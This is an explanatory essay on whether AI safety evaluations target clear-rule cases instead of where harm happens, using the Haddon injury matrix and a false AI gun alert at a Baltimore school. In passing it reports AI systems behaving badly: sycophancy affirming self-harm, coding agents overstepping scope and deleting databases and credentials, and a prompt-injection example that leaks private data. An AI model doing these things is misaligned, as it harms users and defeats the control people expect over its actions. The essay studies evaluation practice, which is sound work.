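# Do AI safety evaluations concentrate where rules are clear rather than where harm occurs?

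## What does it mean for evaluations to follow clear rules rather than harm?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can cause harm, or does. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and outside auditors and academics run their own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of research priorities in technical AI safety, says that regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments, and that these assessments help determine whether systems that cost billions of dollars reach the public.

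Whoever writes a safety test must decide which answers count as safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) quotes an easy case from TrustLLM, a widely cited test of language models. The model plays a babysitter and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Nobody will dispute which answer is safe. Writing an answer key is harder for a companion chatbot that has talked to a lonely man every night for five months, because people disagree about what the chatbot should have done. If evaluators concentrate on cases like the babysitter while people come to harm in cases like the lonely man's, much of the testing effort is misdirected.

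Concentrating evaluations where rules are clear rather than where harm occurs would be an example of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look even when the thing sought is probably elsewhere. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Several writers think AI research favors what is easy to study over what matters most. Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave a talk titled *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that people who work on language models are fixated on what is easy to measure. John Wentworth, in the forum post *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most safety researchers of picking easy problems over those on which humanity's survival may depend. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety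 in Generative AI*, reports the argument that evaluations don't match real-world harm, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) takes up a similar theme using 1,331 incidents involving children. However, Wentworth is worried about future catastrophe and the child-safety researchers about harm that has already happened, so their criticisms support moving effort in different directions.

### The basic terms

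In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe safety evaluation as assessing the extent to which a system can produce harmful outputs. An evaluator might check whether a chatbot will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that safety also depends on outcomes, since harm comes from what happens when somebody acts on an answer. Safety evaluation therefore also includes red-teaming, in which people act as attackers, and studies that follow actual users.

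A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. For example, a benchmark could contain 500 harmful requests and score each model by the share it refuses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. They cite an experiment on language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were close to those of more reliable models. Unsafe medical advice breaks a clear rule, so unclear rules can't be the whole reason benchmarks miss harm.

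A specification states what a system should and should not do, and is used to judge its behaviour. It might include a rule such as "Never give instructions for making nerve gas". OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents of this kind for their models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. A chatbot can pass verification and still hurt people in ways that nobody thought to write down. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider such gaps between what people specify and what they intend hard to avoid when the task is complex and open-ended.

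The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). In a typical incident, described in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers try out changes, reportedly deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS along with its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard, and some databases record hazards too.

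Counts of incidents mean little without exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day has ten times the exposure of one that holds a hundred thousand. If each is involved in three incidents a day, the less-used chatbot is more dangerous per conversation. Injury researchers commonly divide harm by exposure to make such comparisons. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles. They add that this estimate may stop being accurate if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

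Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, carry the idea over to test scores. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of requests not refused gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm query per 100,000 and 7 unrefused hateful or toxic ones, a much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. These figures still don't measure harm, because one reply that encourages a suicide may outweigh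 any number of insults. Safety engineers define risk by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, *Risk of What?*, 2025). Adding up different kinds of harm therefore requires a severity weight, a number that makes a grave harm count for more than a slight one.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Complaints about a mismatch between evaluations and harm combine three separate claims, about what is tested, where harm occurs, and what would happen if testing effort shifted.

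The claim about testing is that evaluators concentrate on situations where it is clear what the system should do. Yu and colleagues give this some support by describing current benchmarks as mostly predefined prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", though something can be easy to measure for reasons other than a clear rule. Refuting the claim would require a representative sample of evaluations in which unclear situations make up at least as large a share as they do in ordinary use. For example, if nine in ten tests and nine in ten ordinary conversations involve clear situations, evaluators aren't concentrating on clear situations.

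Tests should be classified by the guidance the system had when it acted, not by their answer keys. Every scored test has an answer key, so classifying by keys would make every test seem to follow clear rules. Stating the rule in the test can also hide the failure that evaluators are looking for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user asked. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt included a passage spelling out the permitted scope, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else.

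The claim about harm is that it concentrates in situations where it is unclear what the system should do. This could mean that unclear situations account for most of the total harm, or that they cause more harm per exposure. A rare but treacherous kind of request could cause a lot of harm per exposure while adding little to the total. Incident records would count against the first reading if, after weighting for severity, most of the harm came from conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as fraud. They would rule out the second if they showed that harm per exposure was no higher in unclear situations.

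Such records are also biased toward harm that is easy to verify. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, distinguish tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, over which reasonable people often disagree. It is easy to confirm that a child broke an arm, but not that a violent video harmed the child who watched it, even if the child cried. Fearnley and colleagues consider this one reason safety engineers long confined themselves to physical harm. The bias doesn't exactly match the division between clear and unclear cases, because tangible harm can follow from an unclear order, as the PocketOS deletion did. But the distress that a companion chatbot may cause is intangible, so databases probably undercount it, and people also disagree about what the chatbot should do. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and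 how severe the harm is remain limited for most AI risks.

The third claim is that moving evaluation effort from clear situations to unclear ones would prevent more harm. This could be false even if the other two claims are true. If few people have been harmed by weapon instructions written by a chatbot, that would be equally consistent with useless tests and excellent ones. If the tests are keeping the number low, moving that effort elsewhere would be a mistake. The claim would also fail if tests of unclear situations found problems that developers had no agreed way to fix.

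In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, in its model GPT-4o, which affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A better test might well have helped. But the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which describes that episode, also judges that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods. In those cases, developers lacked the will or the organisation to apply what people already knew, and more testing of unclear situations would not have fixed that.

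### What "unclear" covers

Rules can fail to settle a case in different ways, as four situations show. In the first, a user asks a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon capable of mass killing. The rule against helping is clear, and evaluators test for it heavily. Hardly anyone thinks the chatbot should comply, but the rule is harder to apply to some related requests, because some laboratory protocols can be used for both medicine and attacks, and a user can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

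A user can confide in a companion chatbot for months without any single reply breaking a rule. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that most safety mechanisms judge one exchange at a time. Such mechanisms would let the whole conversation through. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, but cautions that the accounts do not establish causation. Evaluators can address the technical part of the problem by scoring whole conversations. The other part is that the rule is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about what the system should do. They agree that it must not encourage suicide, but not on how much affection it should show or whether it should ever tell a user who enjoys its company to log off and phone a friend.

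An order to "clean up the server" is unclear in a different way. It is underspecified, because it doesn't say whether the system should act, on what, or how far. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two pieces of junk, and an old-looking file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they illustrate destroyed the passwords. This involves no moral disagreement, since the user, the developer and any bystander would all call the result a mistake. The agents that made it didn't know what the user wanted, and they could have asked.

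In the remaining case, a pupil uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate and passes it round the school. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, such incidents have greatly increased because open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, have made deepfake tools widely accessible, and because some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse requests for such images. Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as a market failure, since the harm falls on the victim rather than the product's maker.

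Almost everyone agrees that this conduct is wrong, but nobody effectively prevents it, so the rule is clear but unenforced. A more careful specification would not help the classmate. Such cases belong with the clear ones, even though the response to them is muddled. Classifying them as "unclear" would make the claim about harm true only by stretching the meaning of the word. If they make up a large share of serious harm, they are evidence against that claim.

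Dividing behaviours by whether the rules are clear and whether evaluations test them gives four cells. If evaluations follow clear rules rather than harm, most tests should fall in the upper left (clear and tested) and most harm in the lower right (unclear and untested). A lot of harm in the upper right (clear but untested) would also be a mismatch, but ambiguity would not explain it. Some evaluations fall in the lower left (unclear but tested). *CompanionSafe* (2026) has a grader read entire synthetic companion conversations and flag, among other things, behaviour that a user might reasonably experience as infidelity, which is a highly contested standard. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes 229 real conversations in which the first violation appears only after the opening turn, but these last two to five turns rather than months. The entries below are examples of what belongs in each cell and don't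 show how much each cell contains.

| | Tested | Untested or barely tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear rule** | Requests for weapon instructions | Fake nude images from apps and open models without effective safeguards |
| **Unclear** (contested rule or underspecified instruction) | Short companion conversations in *CompanionSafe* and *EUDAIMONIA*; tidy-up requests in the experiments of Qu and colleagues | Companion relationships that last for months |

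## What is the Haddon matrix, and can it describe AI harm?

The Haddon matrix is a table for finding the causes of an injury and the points at which someone could have prevented or reduced it. Its rows are the periods before, during and after the injury. Its columns are the injured person, the thing that hurt them, and the physical and social environment. William Haddon Jr., a physician and engineer who in 1966 became the first head of the US government's traffic safety agency, developed it for road crashes. Others have since applied it to house fires, school violence and bombings.

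Whether a rule was clear is only one fact about a harmful event. How much damage a chatbot's bad answer does also depends on who reads it, what the app does next and whether anyone steps in. A test of the model alone can miss most of these factors, and the matrix can show how many it misses.

### How injuries came to have patterns

Injuries behave much like infectious diseases, although the word "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen them coming. They come in sudden outbreaks, vary with the seasons, and are more common in some regions and social classes than in others. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) credits the epidemiologist John Gordon with first seeing this about 30 years earlier. *From monocausality to systems thinking* (Hulme and Finch, 2015) describes how Gordon compared a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe with a nightclub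 fire. In both, the number of cases rose steeply at the start.

In a well-known counterexample from statisticians, horse kicks in a Prussian cavalry regiment fit the pattern expected from chance. Haddon replied that cavalry service, Prussian soldiers and contact with horses were far from randomly distributed.

An infectious disease has an agent, something in the environment without which the disease cannot occur, such as the parasite that causes malaria. Gordon thought the agent of an injury was an object such as a loose floorboard, but people also fall where no board is loose. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson proposed energy as a better answer. He argued that all injuries result from an exchange of mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical energy. Haddon reached nearly the same conclusion three months later without having heard or read Gibson's paper. He added substances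 such as water and carbon monoxide, which interfere with the body's own use of energy, and counted frostbite as damage from a lack of heat.

Haddon also separated the agent from whatever carries it. A mosquito carries the malaria parasite, a power line carries electricity, and a moving car carries mechanical energy. He called lifeless carriers vehicles and living ones vectors. The distinction is practical because prevention often has to work on the carrier, as when engineers change the design of cars because they can't eliminate momentum.

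### A car crash in twelve cells

Suppose a driver takes a wet, unlit bend too fast at night, leaves the road and hits a tree. The top row of the matrix covers the time before the crash, and each column covers a different kind of factor. The driver had slept badly (person), the tyres were worn (vehicle), no sign warned of the bend (physical environment), and the driver's employer expected staff to drive home after double shifts (social environment).

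The middle row covers the crash itself. Haddon notes that even a low-speed crash typically does its damage in well under a tenth of a second, so by then the driver's skill no longer matters. The harm depends on whether the driver wore a seat belt, whether the front of the car crumples and absorbs the force, and whether there was a guard rail in front of the tree. The social cell is hard to fill. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* (Yan and Yu, 2019) lists nothing there in its sample matrix for traffic crashes. A law or custom that gets people to buckle up is a reasonable entry, because it protects them during the crash.

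After the crash, the driver's chances depend on whether a passenger knows first aid, whether the car doors still open, whether an ambulance can get through the traffic, and whether the region pays for good emergency care.

Each cell of the table lists measures that could have helped. Several come from Yan and Yu, and others from *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a handout by the Iowa Department of Transportation.

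| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Sleep, sobriety, good eyesight | Sound brakes and tyres | Lighting, warning signs, gentler bends | Speed limits, limits on working hours |
| **During** | Wearing a seat belt | Crumple zones, padded interior | Guard rail in front of the tree | Seat-belt laws and customs |
| **After** | First-aid skills | Fuel tank that does not ignite, doors that open | Rescue equipment, clear roads | Emergency care, insurance |

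A measure belongs in the row for the phase when it takes effect. A seat belt belongs in the crash row because it works during the crash, even though the factory fitted it years earlier. People who use the matrix must also decide what counts as the event. In a house fire, it could be when someone drops a cigarette, when the sofa catches fire, or when smoke overcomes a child. The choice is arbitrary, but it determines what counts as before and after the event.

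### Ten strategies and a way to choose among them

In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker (2009) look back on a 1973 article in which Haddon set out ten strategies for limiting damage from energy. The examples below apply these strategies to roads.

1. Do not create the hazard: hold a meeting by phone so that nobody has to drive.
2. Create less of it: lower the speed limit.
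3. Prevent its release: fit brakes and tyres that keep the car on the road.
4. Slow the release or spread it out: build cars that crumple gradually.
5. Separate people from it in space or time: route lorries away from schools.
6. Put a barrier in between: install guard rails.
7. Change the surface that people strike: pad the dashboard.
8. Make people more resistant: treat brittle bones.
9. Detect the damage quickly and stop it from getting worse: send an ambulance.
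10. Repair the damage: provide surgery and rehabilitation.

Haddon illustrated the fifth strategy with the evacuation of the Bikini islanders, whose home the United States used for nuclear tests. Most of the ten strategies allow for the energy being released. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974), Baker and Haddon argue mainly that people can still do a great deal to reduce injuries from accidents they cannot prevent.

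Neither the matrix nor the list provides a way to choose between measures, so Carol Runyan, an injury researcher, later added a third dimension to the matrix. Users score each option against a set of criteria and decide how much weight to give each one. Hulme and Finch list the criteria as effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity, stigmatization, the preferences of the people affected, and feasibility.

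A town with many fatal fires started by cigarettes could have firefighters install free smoke detectors in homes whose residents prove with tax records that they are poor, or it could back a rule requiring self-extinguishing cigarettes. The detectors cost taxpayers money and may embarrass recipients. The cigarette rule restricts manufacturers and is probably outside the town's powers. If someone who cares most about manufacturers' freedom and someone who cares most about poor families' dignity use the third dimension, they have to state what they disagree about, though they will still disagree.

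### What attention to drivers left out

Haddon complained that most earlier research had looked almost exclusively for the shortcomings of the people involved. Investigators of a crash asked what the driver had done wrong. That question covers only one of the matrix's twelve cells, the driver before the crash, and leaves out the vehicle, the road and the rescue.

Hugh De Haven, whom Haddon regarded as a founder of modern injury control, focused on how people are injured rather than why accidents happen. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He realised that injury depends on how the body meets the surface and how much force it can bear, rather than on speed itself. Astronauts, for example, reach enormous speeds without injury because the rocket accelerates them gradually. According to Haddon, De Haven's work showed that a substantial majority of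 the people killed inside vehicles would have survived, often unhurt, if designers had protected them properly against a crash.

Motorcycle helmets offer this kind of protection. They protect riders in a crash but don't make them ride better or prevent the crash. When US states became free to repeal their helmet laws without losing funding, most repealed or materially weakened them, and motorcyclists' death rates rose again, according to the textbook chapter *Identifying and Choosing Prevention Strategies*. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more riding, but the rise is what one would expect if helmets save lives.

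Drivers still matter. Some drivers who knew their cars had anti-lock brakes chose to drive in worse conditions, and others had never learned to use the brakes properly. Cars with anti-lock brakes were more likely than the same models without them to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, which testing the brakes on a track would not have revealed.

Road safety researchers studied the driver and neglected the vehicle, and much AI testing may do the opposite. A benchmark that sends prompts to a language model and scores the replies tests the model, which corresponds to the vehicle, and leaves out nearly everything else.

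### From cars to AI systems

With self-driving cars, the agent is still mechanical energy, so the matrix needs little change. In 2019 a group of injury researchers combined it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. The researchers divided the vehicle into hardware and software, and the physical environment into roads and the communication networks that connect cars. The human and the social environment bring the total to six layers.

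An earlier version of the matrix, for cars that still need a driver ready to take over, separated the roles of human and machine. The 2019 version lets these roles overlap because in a highly automated car several layers take part in the driving, and one can make up for a failure in another.

The researchers wanted developers to use this matrix to write tests. An analyst would take a crash, ask what each layer could have done before, during and after it, and turn the answers into scenarios for testing the next car. The researchers cited airbags as a warning. Engineers had designed them for upright passengers the size of an adult man, and the airbags then killed children and short women in front seats. A test with a man-sized dummy examines the airbag but leaves most of the "person" column blank. The idea is sensible, but it is still a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that cars tested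 this way hurt fewer people.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The framework borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It traces incidents to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools and information an agent has, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such text is a system factor. Developers could improve the filter or block pages known to be dangerous. The framework is meant to explain why incidents happen, so it has less to do with rescue and repair, which fill the bottom row of Haddon's matrix.

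No published work seems to apply the matrix to AI safety evaluations in general. The mapping below is therefore an illustration that follows no established method, and someone else could reasonably set the boundaries between categories differently.

The person is whoever gets hurt, which may not be the user. When a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate, the classmate may never have opened the app. The agent is whatever reaches the person and does the damage, such as the image, dangerous advice, a false accusation, or a command that deletes files. The vehicle is the AI system that delivers it, so an "AI agent" is a vehicle in Haddon's terms, not an agent. Haddon also counted assassins among the carriers of injury, so the pupil who makes and spreads the image is a vector.

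The physical environment includes cameras, phones and screens, and by extension the software around the AI system, such as its access to files and backups. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, its access to the backups was part of this environment. The social environment consists of laws, company policies, staff training and customs. A school with no plan for dealing with fake nude images has a gap in this column, whichever app the pupil used.

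### The bag of chips

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and his friends waited for a ride home after football practice. The school's security cameras were connected to Omnilert, an AI system that looks for objects resembling guns, and it flagged Allen. According to a later lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90% (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and passed it on.

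Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

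Four students sued in November 2026. Their lawyers say in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) that officers with drawn guns ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, which describes the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the message that cancelled the alert. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. School officials said principals had been trained in person, but the officials had no attendance logs to prove it.

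If the detention is the event, everything up to 7:23 goes in the top row. Each cell below holds a measure that might have prevented or reduced the harm. Several are recommendations from the inspector general or the students' lawyers, and the rest are illustrations.

| Phase | Students | Detector | Cameras, phones and dispatch software | School and police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Nothing that anyone could fairly ask of them | Fewer false alarms | Better light and camera angles; a cancellation that stays visible when the user zooms in | Fewer recipients; regular training; a check with the safety office before anyone calls the police |
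| **During** | Knowing how to respond to armed officers | An alert image that always shows its current status | A dispatch system that passes the cancellation to officers on their way | Officers who know that the report came from an AI alert and assess the evidence themselves |
| **After** | Counselling | Adding the false alarm to the detector's future tests | Logs of who saw which message, and when | An independent inquiry; public figures on errors; compensation |

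A test of the detector alone would show it footage of guns and harmless objects, then count the false alarms and the guns it missed. This covers one cell, the detector before the event. Varying the light and camera angle in the footage could cover a little of the next cell. That would be worthwhile because the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag. The other ten cells would stay empty. Treating the event as starting at 7:04 instead would move some entries down a row, but the test would cover no more than before.

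A more ambitious test could include the people who review the alerts, but it would still have missed the problem. The school's reviewers recognised the error and cancelled the alert within two minutes, so the evening of 20 October would have counted as a success. Finding the fault would have required a drill that continued after the cancellation and included a principal looking at a phone and a police dispatcher at the other end.

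*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes the case as mainly a failure of the system's robustness, and lists the lack of human confirmation before an armed response as a contributing cause. The timeline doesn't support that contributing cause. Three people checked the alert and reached the right answer, but it did not get to the officers in time, and adding another reviewer would not fix that. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that "you have multiple failure points" when something really bad happens.

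Testing the detector is still worthwhile, because false alarms are common and nobody would have called the police without this one. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the alerts that didn't require a call showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes. But thousands of alerts have reached school staff since 2023, and somebody could mishandle any of them.

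Making the detector less sensitive would reduce that number but might cause it to miss a real gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the attack has sued, alleging that the system was running and failed to detect the handgun. The court has not yet established whether this is true. A detector test can measure both false alarms and missed guns, but the matrix can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one gun.

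### Where AI harm does not fit

Haddon's method requires a necessary agent, and most AI harm has nothing that corresponds to energy. Treating the AI model as the agent would repeat Gordon's mistake with the floorboard, because the same harms can occur without AI. People made fake nude images with photo editors before they had AI, and teenagers have been held at gunpoint because a human mistook something for a weapon. Calling the image or the false accusation the agent is closer to Haddon's meaning, but these have no common unit. Engineers can measure how much force a ribcage withstands and design a car to keep the force below that limit, but nobody knows how much flattery a lonely person can take from a chatbot without harm, or what unit to measure it in. Strategies such as "create less of it" are therefore much less precise for chatbots than for cars.

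Public health methods may also help with some intentional harm. PRB, a US organisation that studies population, recounts that C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general, argued against leaving intentional injury to criminal justice alone. By the 1990s most public health leaders agreed that some methods for preventing unintentional injury could also reduce violence.

Yan and Yu built their matrix for terrorist bombings in subways. They looked at 111 attacks between 1970 and 2017, then asked nine experts to fill in the cells. The experts' entries included the attackers' determination and ability, as well as first-aid kits and evacuation routes. Unlike a tree beside a road, an attacker can adapt to a safeguard. A developer who blocks one way of making fake nude images has to expect users to look for another, so a matrix for deliberate misuse needs frequent revision.

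Slow harm fits the matrix less well. Haddon proposed defining injuries as damage from energy that appears within 48 hours, partly to distinguish them from diseases. If a companion chatbot makes someone more isolated over five months, there is no single event to put in the middle row. An analyst could treat each conversation as an event, but almost every one would look harmless. Counting only crises, such as suicide attempts, would leave out everyone who became miserable without reaching one.

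Haddon thought the distinction between injury and disease was partly a matter of language. People call the harm from a large dose of toxic gas an injury, but they call the harm from small doses over years a disease. Research on long-term exposure may be the better model for companion chatbots. In such studies, researchers follow people over time and test whether those with more exposure fare worse.

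The matrix also sorts causes without ranking them, so a trivial cause looks the same as a decisive one. Salio, Pirisi and colleagues (2022), in *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*, asked ten experts how to set up emergency medical posts in war zones. The experts sorted 148 items into the matrix and used their own judgement to mark ten as priorities. An empty cell also doesn't prove that a test is missing something important, because some cells contain little that anyone could test. The cell for the Kenwood students' own conduct before the event, for example, contains nothing useful.

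Another weakness is that the matrix doesn't show how causes in different cells interact, as they often do. At Kenwood, the layout of a text message on a phone mattered because a principal with little training was looking at it, and because that principal could set off a police response. The matrix puts the phone in one column and the principal in another, without showing the connection between them. Hulme and Finch found that research on sports injuries mostly studies the individual athlete, and they want injury researchers to add methods that model such connections. The Swiss cheese model does some of this for automated cars, since it can be used to identify which other layer could have covered for the one that failed.

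### Adding clarity to the matrix

The matrix has no row or column for whether people disagreed about what should happen, or whether anybody had clear instructions. Ezell and colleagues come closest, by listing unclear user intentions among their contextual factors. But they treat clarity as one cause among many, and they consider only what the user asked for, although a police officer or a school principal can also act on unclear instructions.

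A better approach is to label each cell by whether the standard that applied there was clear, contested, underspecified, or clear but unenforced. Runyan's third dimension is a precedent for adding an axis, although it is used to judge remedies rather than to describe the rules in force when the harm occurred.

The labels differ from cell to cell even within the Kenwood case. Whether a bag of chips is a gun has a clear answer. How confident the software should be before it raises an alarm is contested, because parents who fear a shooting and parents who fear the police may want different thresholds. Whether schools should use such detectors at all is also contested. The rule for reporting an alert was fairly clear on paper. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, the safety department calls the police if it validates an alert, and other staff receive notifications only for awareness.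 But the rule seems not to have been effectively enforced, because the principal could still report a cancelled alert and nothing stopped it from reaching the police as a live threat.

A researcher who had to give the whole incident one label could therefore defend either "clear" or "contested", depending on which cell they had in mind. Studies that sort incidents by clarity need to set a labelling rule in advance, such as always labelling the conduct closest to the harm. At Kenwood that was the armed response to an alert that officials had cancelled 17 minutes earlier, and hardly anyone thinks it should have happened. Under this rule the incident is "clear", which is evidence, though only from one case, against the claim that harm concentrates where rules are unclear. The incident still supports the complaint that tests are aimed at the wrong place, since a test of the detector would have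 missed most of what went wrong.

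## What do AI safety evaluations test, and what decides the choice?

Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed use a fixed set of test data chosen in advance. This is like testing the Omnilert detector on prepared footage, except that the material is text. Their other counts help show what evaluators look for, though none directly measures how clear the rules were.

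### What 210 benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI fairness, plus a preprint library. They looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They coded the papers in batches and found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

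Two authors tried the coding scheme on ten items and discussed where they differed. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each person's labels. Because the second author did not label the benchmarks independently, this procedure gives no figure for coder agreement. Stopping when nothing new turns up also works better for finding out what kinds of benchmark exist than for estimating how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

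They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the US defence secretary who talked about known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Its two dimensions are whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | ToxiGen, which measures toxic language |
| Risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand well | 33 | GPTFuzz, which varies prompts automatically to find new ways past a model's safeguards |
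| Problems that researchers have documented but safety tests mostly ignore | 5 | CARNOVEL, which tests self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions |
| Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 | LLMArena, which has several models interact |

This lopsidedness arises partly because someone has to think of a risk before writing benchmark items for it. A search for the word "benchmark" also misses most red-teaming and most studies of users, where surprises are more likely. Counting papers gives the same weight to a benchmark that every developer runs as to one that nobody has used since it was published.

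A risk can be well known without being clearly specified. Hate speech is a well-known risk, and many benchmarks have preset prompts for it, yet Yu and colleagues point out that whether a sentence counts as hate speech or as protected expression can depend on who is speaking and to whom. A failure can also be clearly a mistake even though nobody foresaw it, for example if several AI agents working together all copy one agent's error.

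So the figure of 170 is only indirect evidence that evaluators concentrate on situations where the rules are clear. People have had longer to agree on rules for familiar risks, so familiar situations and clear ones probably overlap somewhat. A direct test would require classifying the items by the guidance that the system had.

The counts of scoring methods have a similar limitation. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 score models mainly or entirely by the share of answers that pass or fail. Pass-or-fail scoring suits a request for nerve gas, where the model either helps or doesn't, better than a long conversation with a grieving user, where a reply could be kind in one sentence and harmful in the next. But evaluators can also use it in unclear situations, for example by checking whether an agent deleted a file it should have asked about.

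In 143 benchmarks, the model gets a single message and gives a single reply, so these tests can't detect harm that builds up over weeks. But a single message can raise a contested question, and a long conversation can consist entirely of attempts to extract a bomb recipe.

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. The other 174 treat all failures alike, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a model's failures are the kind that hurts people most. This mismatch between evaluations and harm has nothing to do with whether the rules are clear.

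### Gaps that unclear rules don't explain

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks with the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The Code lists what regulators want developers to examine, including capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks and tendencies such as discriminating against people. The researchers built a sample of 597 questions labelled by people to validate a language model's judgement, then had the model sort 194,955 benchmark questions into the Code's categories.

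On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. The questions came from six benchmarks, and 59% of them came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects such as law and chemistry. MMLU was not designed to test whether a model would copy itself to another server. Of the six, only BBQ, which measures social bias, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit falsehoods, are specialised safety benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues wanted to know whether the tests that developers commonly report could show compliance with EU rules, and their answer is useful for that purpose but a poor guide to safety testing as a whole.

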